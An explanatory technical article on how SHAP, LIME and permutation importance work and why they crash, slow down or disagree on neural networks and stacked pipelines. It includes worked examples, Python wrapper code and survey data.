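# How reliable are SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on neural networks and hybrid model pipelines?

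## What do SHAP, LIME and permutation importance compute, and what do they need from a model?

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance are methods for finding out which inputs a machine-learning model relies on. A bank's credit model, for instance, may take thirty facts about an applicant and return only a probability of default. If the model consists of a thousand decision trees or several million network weights, nobody can work out the reasons for that probability by reading the trees or weights. The three methods instead change the inputs, record what happens to the output, and reduce the result to one number per input.

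An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to a model's output. An explainer is a program that computes attributions for a trained model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explainer lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether the prediction is based on sensible evidence.

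The flu example is a local explanation, because it concerns a single prediction. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) contrasts this with a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves in general. SHAP and LIME produce local explanations, although practitioners often average SHAP attributions over many rows to get a global ranking of features. Permutation importance produces a global explanation directly.

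### The models and the two families of explainer

A tree model sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it usually adds up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. Many credit scores come from models of this type. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, as in a phone app that names the plant in a photograph. Practitioners also combine models. In a stacked model, a final stage called the meta-model takes the predictions of several base models as its inputs. A property website might use a linear regression, a tree model and a neural network to estimate the price of a house, and train a small meta-model to weigh the three estimates. A hybrid pipeline chains components of different kinds. An insurer could use a neural network to turn a photograph of a dented car into 512 numbers, then feed those numbers and the car's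 age and mileage to a tree model that predicts the repair bill.

A model-specific explainer reads the internals of one type of model, such as the split points of a tree or the gradients of a network. This makes it fast but unusable on other types. A model-agnostic explainer uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for this design because it also covers classifiers that don't exist yet. A model-agnostic explainer can, in principle, treat the whole house-price or car-damage system as a single function from raw inputs to final output, which an explainer built only for trees or only for networks cannot do.

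### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its definition of a fair attribution from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep their real values while the others count as absent, and $v(S)$ is the model's output under that coalition. With $F$ for the full set of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

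$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the change in output from adding feature $i$, averaged over all orderings.

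Take a model with three features, $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$, and explain its output at the input (1, 1, 1), with an absent feature set to 0. The output is 2 with every feature present and 0 with none. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds | $x_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
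| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The formula gives the same result. For $x_1$ the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$. The product $x_1 x_2$ adds 1 to the output only when both factors are present, and each factor gets half of that 1. The attributions 0.5, 0.5 and 1 add up to 2, the difference between the output for this input and the output with every feature absent.

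Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starting from three requirements. Local accuracy means the attributions, plus a base value, add up to the model's output. Missingness means a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. Among explanations that add up one term per feature, only the Shapley values meet all three requirements.

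The theorem settles the attributions once $v$ is fixed, but it leaves open what "absent" means, and most models cannot accept a row with a hole in it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation: $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that share the known values in $S$. Because that average is hard to estimate, they also offer a shortcut that assumes the features are independent of one another. It fills the absent features from background data, a set of rows that the user supplies, and averages the outputs:

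$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{F \setminus S}\bigr),$$

where $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(K)}$ are the background rows. The toy example used a single background row, (0, 0, 0). With a second row, (1, 1, 1), the attributions halve to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, because replacing a 1 by a 1 changes nothing. The model and the input are the same as before. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, draw the general conclusion that the background data belong to the definition of the quantity: a different background distribution means a different set of correct Shapley values.

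*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies and compares 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they then estimate the Shapley values. These choices are separate, so two programs that both return "SHAP values" can differ on either one.

### KernelSHAP: a regression over coalitions

Exact computation gets out of hand quickly, since every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Eight features have 256 coalitions; thirty have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, gets round this with a linear regression. It runs in four steps:

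1. Draw a number of coalitions. Write each as a row $z$ of ones (feature present) and zeros (feature absent).
2. For each coalition, build artificial rows: present features keep the values of the input under explanation, absent features take their values from the background data. Run the model on these rows and average the outputs to get $v(z)$.
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends only on its size.
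4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(z)$ from the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, with $M$ features and $|z|$ for the number of ones in $z$, KernelSHAP solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The weight $\pi$, called the Shapley kernel, is largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature weighs 1,716 times as much as a coalition of seven. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. These infinite weights in effect impose two constraints: $\phi_0$ must equal the average output on the background data, and the attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output and that average. Lundberg and Lee enforce the constraints by eliminating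 two variables algebraically. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes another common approach, which replaces the infinite weights with a large constant such as one million.

In the toy example, the kernel gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, 1/3. The constraint requires the coefficients to sum to 2, and by symmetry $x_1$ and $x_2$ must have the same coefficient $a$, which leaves $2 - 2a$ for $x_3$. The squared error is smallest at $a = 0.5$, so the regression returns 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the exact Shapley values. The fitted line still misses four of the six coalitions by 0.5 because a straight line cannot reproduce a product, but the kernel's weighting ensures that its slopes are correct.

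Lundberg and Lee proved this equivalence for a regression over all coalitions. Using a sample of coalitions gives an estimate, and *FastSHAP* (2021) notes that KernelSHAP often needs many samples to make it accurate. This sampling noise is one reason attributions change between runs. Errors in $v$ also affect the estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the default version fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, so every attribution assumes independence.

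According to the SHAP documentation, the program evaluates $2M + 2048$ coalitions per explanation by default. Since version 0.47.0, from March 2025, it also selects ten features by default before fitting the regression, and fits it only on those. With these settings, at least thirty features of a forty-feature model get a value of zero, whether or not the model uses them.

### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

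LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a linear model to the outputs of a complicated one, but with a different idea of what the fit is for. Ribeiro and colleagues look for a simple model $g$ that imitates the original model $f$ in the neighbourhood of one input $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

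Here $z$ is a perturbed copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is the same copy in a form people can read, typically a row of ones and zeros marking which words are present or which image patches are visible. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls as copies get further from $x$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

LIME draws several thousand perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model with at most $K$ features to the outputs, and the coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the final coefficients by least squares.

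For tabular data, the LIME library differs from this description in ways a user may not expect. By default it perturbs a numerical column by drawing from a normal distribution centred on the column's mean in the training data, so the copies do not cluster around the input, and only the weights make the fit local. It also splits numerical columns into quartiles, and each of these columns enters the linear model as 1 if the copy's value is in the same quartile as the input's, and 0 otherwise. It draws 5,000 copies, reports ten features, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For images it draws 1,000 copies and switches patches of similar pixels on and off.

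No theorem determines these settings. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen heuristically, so its coefficients need not add up to the model's output and can break the consistency requirement. The toy function shows how much the kernel width can matter if a perturbation sets a feature to 0 and the fit has no penalty and covers all eight combinations. With a very wide kernel, every combination counts equally, and the coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. With a very narrow kernel, only the input and its three nearest neighbours count. Switching off any single feature lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the coefficients are 1, 1 and 1. Both sets of coefficients describe the function correctly, but at different distances from the input.

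Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when the original model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Along with the coefficients, the LIME library returns the $R^2$ of the local fit, which is the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model reproduces. A low $R^2$ gives the user some warning that the linear model imitates the original poorly.

### Permutation importance: break one column and measure the damage

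Permutation importance goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. It measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, and for that it needs something SHAP and LIME do without: the true answers. In the version that scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* describes (scikit-learn is a standard Python library for machine learning), the procedure computes the model's score $s$ on a dataset, shuffles the values of column $j$ among the rows, and computes the score again. The shuffled column keeps its range and its average but no longer has anything to do with the target. After $K$ repetitions, with $s_{k,j}$ for the score after shuffle $k$, the importance is

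$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}.$$

The code, in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*, sets $K$ to 5 by default.

scikit-learn's worked example uses a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes, with an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles per column, the blood measurement labelled s5 scores 0.204, body-mass index 0.176, blood pressure 0.088 and sex 0.056. These add up to 0.524, more than the model had to lose. Permutation importances, unlike Shapley values, do not divide up a fixed total. They also depend on the score. When scikit-learn measures the same model by its percentage error, sex no longer stands out from the noise, although the other three features keep their order.

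Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio in place of the difference. Their "model reliance" is

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)},$$

the expected loss with the feature scrambled, divided by the expected loss without scrambling. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Values below 1 are possible too, for example where a model treats a feature as positively related to the target when the true relation is negative; scrambling then does it good. In both versions the number describes a particular trained model. A feature can score near zero because the model is poor, and scikit-learn advises checking the model's accuracy on held-out data before computing any importances.

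We can compare the methods directly on the toy function. For permutation importance, we assume that the three features are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and that the model is perfect, so its error before shuffling is zero.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, background (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Share of the output difference of 2 |
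| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Slope over all combinations |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 1 | 1 | 1 | Slope next to the input |
| Permutation importance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Rise in mean squared error |

The ratio of Fisher and colleagues has no value here at all, since a perfect model has a loss of zero in the denominator.

### SHAP the definition and SHAP the library

The word "SHAP" covers two things, and much confusion follows from mixing them up. It is a definition: the Shapley values of a model's expected output. It is also a Python library that contains many estimators of those values, with different requirements and different degrees of accuracy. The library is still changing; SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026. Its general entry point, a class named Explainer, accepts a model and SHAP by default selects an algorithm to suit it, so a user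 can run one of these estimators without having chosen it. SHAP's *API Reference* lists more than a dozen, of which five matter most for neural networks and combined models:

- KernelExplainer runs KernelSHAP on any prediction function, that is, any function that takes rows of features and returns the numbers to be explained.
- PermutationExplainer adds features one at a time in a random order, then goes through the same order backwards, and averages the changes in output; it too works on any prediction function.
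- TreeExplainer computes exact Shapley values from the structure of a tree model, and SHAP supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and most tree models in scikit-learn.
- DeepExplainer passes contributions backwards through the layers of a TensorFlow or PyTorch network, using an adapted form of an earlier method named DeepLIFT, and SHAP describes the result as approximate.
- GradientExplainer averages a network's gradients at points between the input and randomly chosen background rows, a method that SHAP calls expected gradients.

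TreeExplainer, DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer are not model-agnostic. TreeExplainer has to parse the trees. DeepExplainer needs a rule for each type of layer, and the maintainers add these rules piecemeal. For example, version 0.45.1, from May 2024, added one for a single PyTorch activation function. GradientExplainer needs a differentiable model, so it can't be used on a pipeline that includes a tree model. The claim that "SHAP works on any model" is therefore true, within limits, of the definition, KernelExplainer and PermutationExplainer, but not of the fast explainers that account for much of SHAP's good reputation.

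PermutationExplainer is less well known than KernelExplainer but often a reasonable alternative. According to the SHAP documentation, one pass forwards and backwards through an ordering of the features gives exact values for any model whose features interact at most in pairs. The toy function is such a model. The order 1, 2, 3 yields contributions of 0, 1 and 1, the reverse order yields 1, 0 and 1, and the average is the correct 0.5, 0.5 and 1. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that KernelSHAP is also exact for such models when it draws coalitions in complementary pairs. Neural networks can contain interactions among larger groups of features, and for those networks both methods return estimates.

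### What "model-agnostic" takes for granted

A model-agnostic explainer makes no assumptions about a model's internals, but it does make five implicit assumptions about the model's external behavior.

The methods need a function to call. KernelExplainer and LIME accept a plain function, whereas scikit-learn's permutation importance expects a fitted estimator that works with its scoring tools. A scikit-learn linear regression already has the right interface. A hybrid pipeline may exist only as a sequence of scripts that write an intermediate file to disk, in which case someone has to wrap the whole sequence in one function. A neural network must also be in prediction mode. Otherwise dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, makes the output vary between identical calls.

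The input must have a fixed layout. KernelExplainer passes the function a matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature. Many networks take input in a different layout. Recurrent networks, for example, take input with a separate dimension for time. LIME has a class for recurrent networks that flattens the time steps into ordinary columns and reshapes the rows when it calls the model. LIME also requires integer codes in categorical columns, so a function that takes the text "married" or "single" needs a step that converts the codes back to text.

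The output must be numeric because a regression can't fit text labels such as "approve" and "decline". For classifiers, LIME takes probabilities. The choice of number affects what the attributions mean. For example, TreeExplainer by default explains the log-odds of an XGBoost classifier, while KernelExplainer explains whatever the function returns, often a probability.

Model calls must be fast because these methods make so many of them. To explain one prediction from a model with 20 features, using 100 background rows, KernelExplainer by default evaluates 2,088 coalitions, or 208,800 artificial rows. PermutationExplainer evaluates the model 42 times per cycle on each background row, or 42,000 rows over ten cycles. LIME uses 5,000 rows. Permutation importance runs through the whole dataset 100 times, plus once for the reference score, but does this once per model rather than once per prediction.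 In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explanations on a laptop took under three seconds each for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes each for Inception, an image-recognition network. The gap between the two models matters more than the dated timings. Explanations can still be slow on modern hardware. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card for a single configuration of 9,000 loan records with ten features, 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, or some 920 million rows. In a stacked model, every row has to pass through every base model.

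Finally, all three methods need the model to give sensible predictions for inputs that nobody has observed, because they create artificial rows. If KernelSHAP keeps an applicant's age of 22 and fills in "years in current job" from a background row, the result may describe a 22-year-old who has held one job for thirty years. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such implausible rows can lead to misleading attributions. The model still returns a prediction for the row, and KernelSHAP's regression uses it like any other, even though nothing in training ensured that it would be accurate.

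### Four kinds of trouble

A model that doesn't meet an explainer's requirements won't always trigger an error message, and an explainer can cause problems even when the model meets all of them. These outcomes need different fixes, so it helps to give them separate names.

A failed run produces no attributions because it ends in an error, runs out of memory or exceeds its time limit. DeepExplainer can fail when the network contains a layer it has no rule for, and KernelExplainer can fail when the job would take a week.

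A silent failure is a run that finishes without an error but returns attributions that violate the method's definition. If an explainer returned 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the toy function, we could detect the mistake because the attributions sum to 1.5 instead of the output difference of 2. Some SHAP explainers automate this comparison with an additivity check. The check would miss incorrect attributions of 1, 0 and 1, because they sum to 2.

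Run-to-run instability means that repeated runs of one explainer give different attributions for the same model and input. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whom a neural network rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run on the same trained network and application ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Retraining the network can also change the attributions, but it changes the model itself, and Hwang and colleagues measure that effect separately.

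Explainers disagree when they give different attributions for the same model and input. Disagreement need not mean that either program is faulty. On the toy function, narrow-kernel LIME ranks the three features equal, while the Shapley value of $x_3$ is twice that of each other feature. Both calculations are correct and free of random noise, but they measure different properties of the function, so running either one again or for longer would not make the results agree.

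## Why do explainers crash or run out of time on neural networks and stacked models?

Most crashes happen because the explainer can't read the model's internals or passes data to the model in a form it doesn't accept. Model-agnostic explainers run out of time or memory because they run so many artificial rows through the model.

### Models and layers that the explainer can't read

*From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. A user passed a StackingClassifier, scikit-learn's stacked model, to TreeExplainer and got an error saying that TreeExplainer did not support this type of model. TreeExplainer checks a model's class and then copies its split points and leaf values. Even if every base model in a stack is a tree model, the stack as a whole is not, because scikit-learn's default meta-model is a logistic regression,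 which has no splits.

Passing the stack's `predict_proba` function to KernelExplainer or PermutationExplainer avoids the crash. Running TreeExplainer on each base model separately also avoids it, but this explains the base models, not the stack. Sometimes the only problem is that another library has wrapped the model. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) cites a user who wanted to convert a model from PyCaret, a library that automates model building, into a plain LightGBM classifier so that SHAP would accept it.

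DeepExplainer has the same problem on a smaller scale because it needs a separate rule for each type of layer. Roy and colleagues list failures in both PyTorch and Keras on recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. The LSTM is the best-known type. Users reported similar failures in *Issues*, SHAP's public bug list, in spring 2024. One got an error on an LSTM. Another found that DeepExplainer had no rule for TensorListStack, the operation TensorFlow uses to gather the outputs of a loop. TensorFlow often runs recurrent layers as loops. A third couldn't explain a network in TorchScript, a compiled format for PyTorch models. A fourth got only a warning about an unrecognised layer, which is more dangerous than a crash because it can turn into a silent failure.

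A newer version of the library may have the missing rule. If it doesn't, the user can rebuild the layer from supported parts or try GradientExplainer, which doesn't need such a rule. The last resort is a slower, model-agnostic explainer.

### Inputs in the wrong form

Model-agnostic explainers can cause crashes too, because many models don't accept the flat matrix that KernelExplainer sends them.

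Some networks take two separate inputs, such as a photograph and a table of facts. According to SHAP's release notes, GradientExplainer has accepted multiple inputs since version 0.30.0, released in August 2019. But Roy and colleagues found reports that DeepExplainer failed on such models or returned inconsistent attributions, and in March 2024 a user asked SHAP's maintainers to let the library accept lists and dictionaries as input.

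Sequence models take three-dimensional arrays as input. If a network reads twelve months of account history with three figures per month, it requires blocks of 12 by 3, but the explainer passes it flat rows of 36 numbers, so the network stops with a shape error.

Data frames, which are tables with named columns, cause a less obvious crash. A preprocessing step often picks its columns by name, for instance to rescale "income" and encode "region". KernelExplainer converts the data frame to a bare array before it makes the artificial rows, so those rows have no column names. The preprocessing step then can't find "income" and crashes, even though the same pipeline works when the user calls it directly.

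### One function around the whole system

The usual repair for all of these is a wrapper, a short function that takes the explainer's flat rows, restores the form that each component expects, and returns the final output. Suppose a lender predicts defaults from five numerical facts about an applicant and the twelve months of account history just described. A tree pipeline scores the facts and refers to its columns by name, a recurrent network scores the history, and a logistic regression combines the two scores. This system is stacked, has two inputs, contains a recurrent layer, and needs both a data frame and a three-dimensional array. One function deals with all of that:

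```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import shap

def predict_default(rows):
    rows = np.asarray(rows, dtype=float)
    facts = pd.DataFrame(rows[:, :5], columns=FACT_NAMES)
    history = rows[:, 5:].reshape(-1, 12, 3).astype("float32")
    p_tree = tree_pipeline.predict_proba(facts)[:, 1]
    p_net = network.predict(history, batch_size=4096, verbose=0).ravel()
    scores = np.column_stack([p_tree, p_net])
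    return meta_model.predict_proba(scores)[:, 1]

explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(predict_default, background)
values = explainer.shap_values(applicants, l1_reg=0)
```

`background` and `applicants` are matrices with 41 columns, the five facts followed by the 36 monthly figures in order. `l1_reg=0` turns off the default selection of ten features. If the original table had text or category columns, the function must also restore their types.

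A wrapper can be wrong without crashing. If the 36 columns are ordered by measurement (twelve balances, then twelve payments), the same `reshape` command still runs but scrambles every history. Before running an explainer, it's worth passing a few dozen real rows through the wrapper and checking that the results match the system's normal output to within rounding.

For permutation importance, scikit-learn needs an object with a `fit` method, which it never calls, and a way of scoring predictions: either the object's own `score` method or a scoring function from the user. The data must be a data frame or a two-dimensional array. Since it keeps a data frame intact when it shuffles a column, a StackingClassifier or a pipeline with named columns works without a wrapper. For the lender's system, a thin class is enough:

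```python
from sklearn.base import BaseEstimator
from sklearn.inspection import permutation_importance

class WholeSystem(BaseEstimator):
    def fit(self, X, y=None):
        return self
    def predict(self, X):
        return predict_default(X)

def score(model, X, y):
    return -np.mean((model.predict(X) - y) ** 2)

result = permutation_importance(WholeSystem(), X_test, y_test, scoring=score)
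```

The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), with a minus sign because scikit-learn treats higher scores as better.

### Version conflicts, and repairs that change the output

Some crashes come from software updates rather than the model. SHAP relies on NumPy, pandas and whichever library built the model, and each of these changes on its own schedule. NumPy removed an old type name, `np.int`, in December 2022, and Roy and colleagues cite a user who had trouble with that name when computing SHAP values. SHAP's maintainers adapted the library to the new NumPy in version 0.42.0, released in July 2023. This was their first release in more than a year, and it included many fixes from a copy of the project that volunteers had maintained in the meantime.

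The release notes up to version 0.52.0 list many further repairs that matter for neural networks and combined models:

| Version | Date | Repair or addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45.0 | March 2024 | Fixed a fault in KernelExplainer with TensorFlow models |
| 0.46.0 | June 2024 | Support for NumPy 2, Keras 3 and TensorFlow 2.16; fix for models trained with 16-bit mixed precision |
| 0.48.0 | June 2025 | Support for PyTorch's Identity layer |
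| 0.49.0 | October 2025 | Support for PyTorch's Flatten layer |
| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | TreeExplainer no longer crashes on pandas' nullable column types |

DeepExplainer only gained support for Flatten seven years after it first handled PyTorch, even though many image networks contain this layer and it only rearranges a block of numbers into a row. None of the release notes mentions support for StackingClassifier in TreeExplainer, so the wrapper is still the fix for stacked models.

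Upgrading SHAP is not always possible. Version 0.50.0 dropped support for Python 3.9 and 3.10, so a model that depends on either has to stay with SHAP 0.49.1 or older. It is safest to pin the versions of the explainer and the modelling libraries together and store the list of versions with the model.

Upgrading SHAP can also break working code. For a model with several outputs, SHAP returned a list of matrices, one per output, before version 0.45.0. It now returns a single array. For 100 rows, 20 features and three classes, the old result was a list of three 100-by-20 matrices, and the new one is a 100-by-20-by-3 array. Old code that used `values[1]` to get the attributions for the second class now gets the second row's attributions for all three classes. The current equivalent is `values[:, :, 1]`. Python raises no error at the old line, although a later step may fail on the unexpected shape.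 In March 2024, twelve days after the release, a user reported to SHAP that the new version had broken a PyTorch example in the library's documentation.

Version 0.43.0 had made a smaller change of the same kind: the base values of tree models became a plain list of N numbers, where some models had returned an N-by-1 matrix. In version 0.51.0, released in March 2026, SHAP's maintainers clarified in the documentation that TreeExplainer still returns different shapes for different two-class models. A one-line check of the array's shape right after the explainer runs catches all of these differences.

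### How often does this happen?

Roy and colleagues searched a July 2024 copy of Stack Overflow for questions with one of nine tags related to explanation methods. They discarded duplicates and irrelevant posts, which left 663 questions, mostly about SHAP and LIME. Two annotators sorted these questions into seven categories.

| Category | Questions | Share of all | Without any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
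| Model integration | 206 | 31.07% | 49.51% |
| Visualisation and plotting | 199 | 30.01% | 35.68% |
| Compatibility | 135 | 20.36% | 40.59% |
| Installation | 54 | 8.14% | 35.19% |
| Performance and resources | 45 | 6.78% | 44.44% |
| Disagreement between explainers | 14 | 2.11% | 21.43% |
| Data transformation | 10 | 1.50% | 70% |

The problems with StackingClassifier, recurrent networks and models with several inputs are all classed as compatibility issues. The integration category covers cases where the explainer runs but doesn't suit the model or the workflow, such as LIME on time series. The performance category includes complaints that LIME's probabilities didn't match the model's, as well as slow runs. Among questions that got an accepted answer, the median wait was about 13 hours for integration and 35 hours for installation.

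Sayyadnejad and colleagues studied 999 questions from Stack Overflow and its two sister sites for artificial intelligence and data science. An algorithm grouped the posts into ten topics by their vocabulary, and the researchers then labelled a sample by hand. Troubleshooting made up 38.14% of the questions. Of the questions about interpreting neural networks, 86.36% had no accepted answer, the highest share of any topic. The share was 94.12% for questions about clashes between library versions, but that figure appears to rest on only 17 posts in the labelled sample. These shares look worse than those of Roy and colleagues partly because they include questions that received answers but whose asker didn't accept one.

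LIME seems to be harder than SHAP to connect to a model. Errors in choosing, configuring and connecting models (the "model barriers" topic) accounted for 47.27% of the LIME questions and 12.2% of the SHAP questions.

These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many people ran SHAP without trouble. SHAP accounted for 67.2% of the questions that named an explanation package and LIME for 14.8%, but that may only mean that SHAP has more users. Post counts also understate common faults, because people who find an existing answer don't ask again. Posts about installing the tools, for example, averaged almost 3,700 views each. The counts also miss silent failures, because users who don't notice a problem have no reason to post.

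Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 practitioners, recruited through personal contacts, Facebook groups and LinkedIn. Ten said model integration had affected them most, five said performance and four said compatibility, while 19 said disagreement between explainers. Unlike the question counts, the survey can include people who don't post questions, but answers from 52 volunteers, 19 of them academics, can't establish a failure rate either.

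In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) tested explainers on process monitors, which are models that predict how an ongoing business process will end from the events so far, such as whether a customer will accept a loan offer. They trained a small neural network and an XGBoost model on each of 22 datasets from nine event logs. For ten cases per dataset, they ran LIME and KernelSHAP ten times with different random seeds, on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

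LIME finished on all 22 datasets. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of them, even though Yaacov and colleagues had chosen settings to save memory. It failed on the same 12 datasets with both the neural network and XGBoost, so the type of model was not the cause.

### Why the bill grows so fast

The work that KernelSHAP demands from a model is a simple product:

$$\text{model evaluations} = N \times C \times K,$$

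with $N$ instances to explain, $C$ coalitions per instance and $K$ background rows. A model with 50 features has $2 \times 50 + 2048 = 2148$ coalitions at the default setting. With 100 background rows, one explanation takes $2148 \times 100 = 214{,}800$ evaluations, and a thousand explanations take 214.8 million. A model that handles 10,000 rows per second needs six hours for that. If the wrapper calls the model for one row at a time and each call lasts a millisecond, the same job takes two and a half days. In a stacked model, a single slow base model can dominate the total.

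Memory use also depends on $C \times K$. KernelExplainer builds all the artificial rows for an instance as one table before it runs the model, and the table has $C \times K$ rows and as many columns as the input. With 100 background rows, the default number of coalitions and eight bytes per number, the table takes up only 86 megabytes for 50 features. But process monitors often use one-hot encoding, with a separate column for every possible activity at every position in the sequence. One of the loan logs that Yaacov and colleagues used has 26 activities and sequences of up to 180 events, which can mean 4,680 columns. The default would then be 11,408 coalitions, and the table would need about 43 gigabytes. More columns make the table wider and also raise the default number of coalitions, so for very wide inputs the memory grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

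Yaacov and colleagues found that SHAP slowed down most on datasets with many distinct activities. But the number of activities can't fully explain the crashes, because KernelSHAP crashed on datasets with 26 activities and finished on one with 396. The number of different sequences in the data is a better predictor. All 12 datasets on which KernelSHAP crashed had more than 800 different sequences, and nine of the ten on which it finished had fewer. A background dataset that grew with the variety of the training data would produce this pattern.

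Explainers that finish can also give inconsistent results. Yaacov and colleagues selected events from the top of each explainer's ranking until those events were enough to determine the prediction. They then measured how similar the selections were across the ten runs, on an index where 1 means identical. For the neural networks, LIME averaged 0.80 on the ten datasets where KernelSHAP also finished, but only 0.57 on the 12 where LIME alone finished. Across all 22 datasets, LIME averaged 0.67 for the neural networks and 0.87 for XGBoost.

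KernelSHAP did well on the seven smaller datasets it could handle, where its index averaged 0.90 for the networks. On the three large datasets it finished, each with more than 300 activities, the index fell to between 0.23 and 0.34 for the networks but stayed between 0.77 and 0.97 for XGBoost. Yaacov and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their competing method, but the contrast between large and small datasets doesn't depend on that method.

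*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) reports running times for KernelSHAP on a data-centre graphics card with 16 processor cores. These give an idea of how running time grows with the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Seconds for 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 57 |
| House 16H | 16 | 53 |
| Elevators | 18 | 54 |
| Microaggregation 2 | 20 | 80 |
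| First-order theorem proving | 51 | 436 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 43,125 |

Indian Pines, a dataset of aerial images that record 220 bands of light, has 16 times as many features as the census dataset Adult and took twelve hours, 758 times as long. The stopping rule is a more likely reason for this than the default number of coalitions, which rises only from 2,076 for Adult to 2,488 for Indian Pines. To get reference values, Alkhatib and colleagues ran a version of KernelSHAP until its estimates converged, and if the timed runs also continued until convergence, more features meant many more coalitions. With a fixed number of coalitions, the Indian Pines run would have finished much sooner, but with less accurate attributions.

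### Does the theory rule out a faster method?

TreeExplainer shows that exact Shapley values can be quick to compute when a model has the right structure, but there is almost certainly no such shortcut for neural networks in general. Take a network that outputs 1 when its $n$ yes-or-no inputs satisfy some logical formula and 0 when they don't, and let the background be all $2^n$ possible inputs. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output, so computing them exactly would reveal the average. Multiplying that average by $2^n$ would then give the number of inputs that satisfy the formula. Counting those inputs is a hard problem known as #SAT, and no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only as a power of the formula's size.

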